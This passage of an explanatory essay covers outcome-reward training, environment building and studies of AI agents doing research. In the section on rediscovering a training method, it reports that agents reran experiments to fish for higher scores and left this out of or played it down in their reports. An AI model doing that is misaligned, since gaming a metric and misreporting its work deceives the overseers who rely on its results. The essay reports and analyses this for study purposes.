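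These benchmarks measure finished models, but developers can turn software projects into training tasks in the same way, and a faulty test would then affect what a model learns. Suppose eight attempts at the diagram task include six working programs, only one of which uses the name "get_annotation". GRPO gives that program an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38, whether or not they work. Training would therefore favour guessing the hidden name. If none of the eight used it, they would all fail and the model would learn nothing from them.

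An overly strict test makes the same mistake on every attempt, so more practice on that task can't average it out.

### Tasks that nobody can reset

An accurate test is of little use for training if a developer can't run the task many times. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel illustrated this problem with Amazon's checkout page. Developers can solve it there by building a copy of the site, but they can't copy an electorate, a courtroom or a market. In those settings, the result may take months or years to arrive, and conditions change in the meantime, so a strategy that worked once may fail the next time.

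The policy gradient needs a lot of repetition even under good conditions. In the counting example, a habit that raised the success rate from 20% to 40% stood out clearly after about 800 attempts. A political consultant who worked on ten campaigns a year would need eighty years to work on 800, and no two would have the same candidates and voters.

People learn politics from fewer campaigns than that. Patel blames the difference on model training, which he estimates is roughly a millionth as efficient as human learning. The comparison is rough, but it shows that repeatability matters so much because of how models learn. A learner that could work out from one lost case which argument had failed wouldn't need to try the case a thousand times.

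He also thinks developers are wasting the experience that models get from real use. He estimates that serving users takes 30% to 50% of a developer's computing power and does almost nothing to improve the model. Learning from that work would provide real goals and real consequences, but the training method would have to learn from a single occurrence of each event, since it couldn't reset the user's business and try again.

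### Whether practice on many environments carries over

Developers have a reply to this argument. According to Patel, they are betting that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will acquire general skills, such as planning, recovering from errors and making progress on an ambiguous problem for weeks. The model could then learn a new job within a single session by reading documents and seeing the results of its actions, without any change to its weights. Training might be very inefficient, but the developer would pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

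There is some evidence that skills learned in training carry over to harder or different tasks. Models can now solve more ambitious programming problems over longer periods, as Patel acknowledges. Absolute Zero's Qwen model got better at mathematics after practising only programming, although some of that gain may have come from habits the model already had. But work in both mathematics and programming can be checked quickly, so these results don't show that the skills carry over to running a company.

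Models have done poorly at learning within a session in at least one direct test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has models attempt a complex board game repeatedly, and concludes in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that they struggle to learn from experience. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to improve even after 30 trials in which they could write down what they had learned. One game isn't enough to settle the matter, but the developers' bet depends on this kind of learning.

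Patel's own evidence against the bet is weaker. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about the length of the text, which is only one way long tasks differ from short ones.

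Performance can also be very uneven within a single field. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Some of these tasks may be harder than others, so the gaps don't measure how well skills carry over, but they suggest that a developer can't assume an agent that is good at one part of a job will be good at another.

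### Who builds the environments

The developers' bet requires a huge supply of environments, and people still do much of the work of creating them. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* describes researchers designing the environments, defining the tasks, writing the verifiers and deciding what counts as success. Patel says that copying applications such as Slack and Gmail currently takes a lot of labour, and estimates that developers spend billions of dollars on environments.

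Collecting tasks automatically takes less work. The SWE-bench sets use past changes to software projects, which already come with tests. According to OpenAI, this often goes wrong because the original programmers wrote their descriptions for colleagues, sometimes in the middle of a long discussion. They also wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to accept every correct solution.

Checking the tasks afterwards brings much of the labour back. OpenAI had five engineers review each of the 286 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a total of 1,430 reviews for a benchmark of 731 tasks. At the same rate, 10,000 environments, about the number GLM-5's developers built for software engineering, would need nearly 20,000 reviews.

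Models can now do part of this work. OpenAI's agents ran the tests, inspected the code and studied failed attempts. The human reviewers' judgments overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. OpenAI thinks test flaws are much easier to find than they were recently. Patel expects models to build accurate copies of applications once they are good enough at programming, and thinks progress in using software would then speed up. Rebuilding an application would also be good programming practice.

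A more ambitious approach is to train a model to simulate the environment. According to IBTimes UK, the start-up Induction Labs trained a model to imitate a computer terminal using only experience a model had gathered by exploring. The company claims that its simulator beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of terminal simulation. Even if independent tests confirm this, a terminal is far easier to simulate than a customer or a court because it follows fixed rules and responds within seconds.

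Some tasks can be reset perfectly but take too much compute to repeat. OpenRSI, an open research project, is building environments where agents try to improve the training of AI models and a fixed verifier scores the result. Each of its three sample tasks takes between 5,815 and 20,864 hours to run once on an H100, a high-end AI processor. A single GRPO group of eight attempts at the most compute-intensive task would occupy a thousand of these processors for a week and produce eight scores.

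### Research questions with no answer key

Outcome rewards may be hard to use in science, even though experiments can test theories. Patel argues from the history of science that such a test can take centuries. By his account, Copernicus's sun-centred model of 1543 predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the Earth-centred model it eventually replaced, so a reward for accurate predictions at the time would have favoured the wrong theory. Copernicus's model also implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, and astronomers didn't measure such a shift until 1838.

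Similar research strategies can also succeed in one case and fail in another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another unknown planet, but none existed, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915. Nobody could have known in advance which of the two searches to reward.

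These examples are about major changes in scientific thinking. Most researchers work on smaller questions, and an expert can judge their results soon after they finish. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or found them online. They gave each question to an agent and asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

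One question was about personas, the characters a language model can adopt, and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in tabular data that could make a model's predictions from it unreliable. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, processors for experiments and full web access.

The agents handled nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The human experts found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

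The agents did badly once their first ideas failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, abandoned them all within fourteen hours, and wrote a paper claiming that no approach of this kind could work. Both agents made many small corrections, but neither started again. They had plenty of money left: R&D World reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235 in total.

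The agents also had useful feedback. Their own review system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and raised many of the objections that human experts made later. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to favorable reviews of the early drafts from an outside AI reviewer.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the reward for training better researchers. However, the rejection of two bad papers doesn't show whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. If it gave every paper the same low score, GRPO would produce no learning signal.

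Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written both, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had spent months on their own answers. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) acknowledges that two members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

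GPT-5.6 Sol failed in most of the same ways when the second question was repeated with it, so the result wasn't limited to one model. It used more realistic data, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

A larger study avoids some of these weaknesses. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 agents that wrote 936 papers over twelve weeks. People set broad themes, and the agents chose specific questions within them. In a blind comparison, the agents' papers scored higher than recent human papers for rigour and clarity. But only 20% introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. At least some of the ratings came from language models,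 which may be biased about what counts as new.

The strongest recent models seem to report their work more honestly, though they still rarely finish it to a researcher's standard. Carnegie Mellon University tested nine systems on 15 open scientific problems, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the original researchers. Only 21 passed a check for scientific integrity, and GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them. But Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its quality assessments only about two-thirds of the time.

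### Rediscovering a training method

Agents also struggle with some research goals that have a clear measure of success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report an October test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The test compared their methods with Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation, in which a model rereads its attempts after seeing feedback. Neither model had seen the self-distillation paper in training.

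On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of self-distillation's improvement. But its method slowed training considerably, and part of the gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye credit it with 15%. Even that seems to have come from existing methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents reran their experiments until they got a better score by chance. If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its report. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant reward hacking in their agents' work, possibly because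 those agents had no single number to raise.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the self-distillation paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Even with the idea, the agents had trouble making it work, and neither matched the original.

Fable 5's result may understate its ability, since Kirgis and colleagues say Anthropic deliberately limited the model's performance on frontier AI research. The test also covers only one invention. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, the target in this test was a number, so vague goals can't fully explain why agents struggle with research.

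### Where automated research has worked

Agents have done much better on research problems that have an established test and experiments that take little time and computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, excessive agreement with users and compliance with requests designed to get around safety rules. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor and measured the result on safety benchmarks. It then tried to improve the score without damaging the model's general abilities.

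The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures but didn't eliminate them. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help.

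These agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. The two studies differ in many ways, but repetition and clear feedback probably explain much of the difference in results. At 30 minutes per run, an agent could test 48 methods a day on one processor and compare their scores. The personas agent had no comparable measure of whether its research was becoming more interesting.

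The comparison with people is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight hours gives a person very little time for research, and comparing only the agents' best methods favours the agents. The researchers chose these failures because public benchmarks already existed for them. They acknowledge that such benchmarks are proxies and contrast these tasks with alignment problems that are hard to supervise. The results are good evidence that agents can do useful research on a problem that already has a good measure, but not that they can decide what to measure.

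OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that the use of agents grew across the stages of research between January and August, but they were still rarely used for high-level planning.

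The agents are improving quickly at the work they do get. In a later update, OpenAI estimated that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These estimates cover OpenAI's own kind of work.

Agents that succeed at well-defined tasks can speed up research a great deal without automating it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If agents did half the work a hundred times faster and people did the other half at their usual speed, a project would take just over half as long as before.

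### How far outcome training is to blame

None of these evaluations shows that outcome rewards caused the agents' failures. They test finished models, which also learned from pretraining and often from worked examples or teacher models. Each model also runs inside a program that manages its tools, memory and instructions. When an agent stops with half its budget unused, any of these could be the cause. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing have a poor sense of how much an agent can do in an hour. They also found that agents lost track of instructions when the program condensed their earlier work to save space. To measure the effect of outcome rewards, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them, then give both the same research questions.

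*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) offers more direct evidence, because it trained a model on the measured results of its research ideas, which a system tested in experiments. Training raised the average reward but didn't improve the best ideas, because the model converged on simple ones.

An evolutionary search, which used the results of earlier experiments to guide the next proposals, found a post-training method within ten rounds that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard version of GRPO. It also found a way to cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The model could therefore produce better ideas than those reinforcement learning taught it to prefer, at least when it had a record of what had worked.

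This resembles the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, but it may be a larger drawback in research. Suppose one model's ideas always improve a result by 2 points, while a second model's ideas improve it by 10 points one time in ten and otherwise do nothing. Rewarding the average result favours the first model, because it averages 2 points and the second averages 1. But a research group that can test ten ideas and keep the best would gain about 6.5 points on average from the second model.
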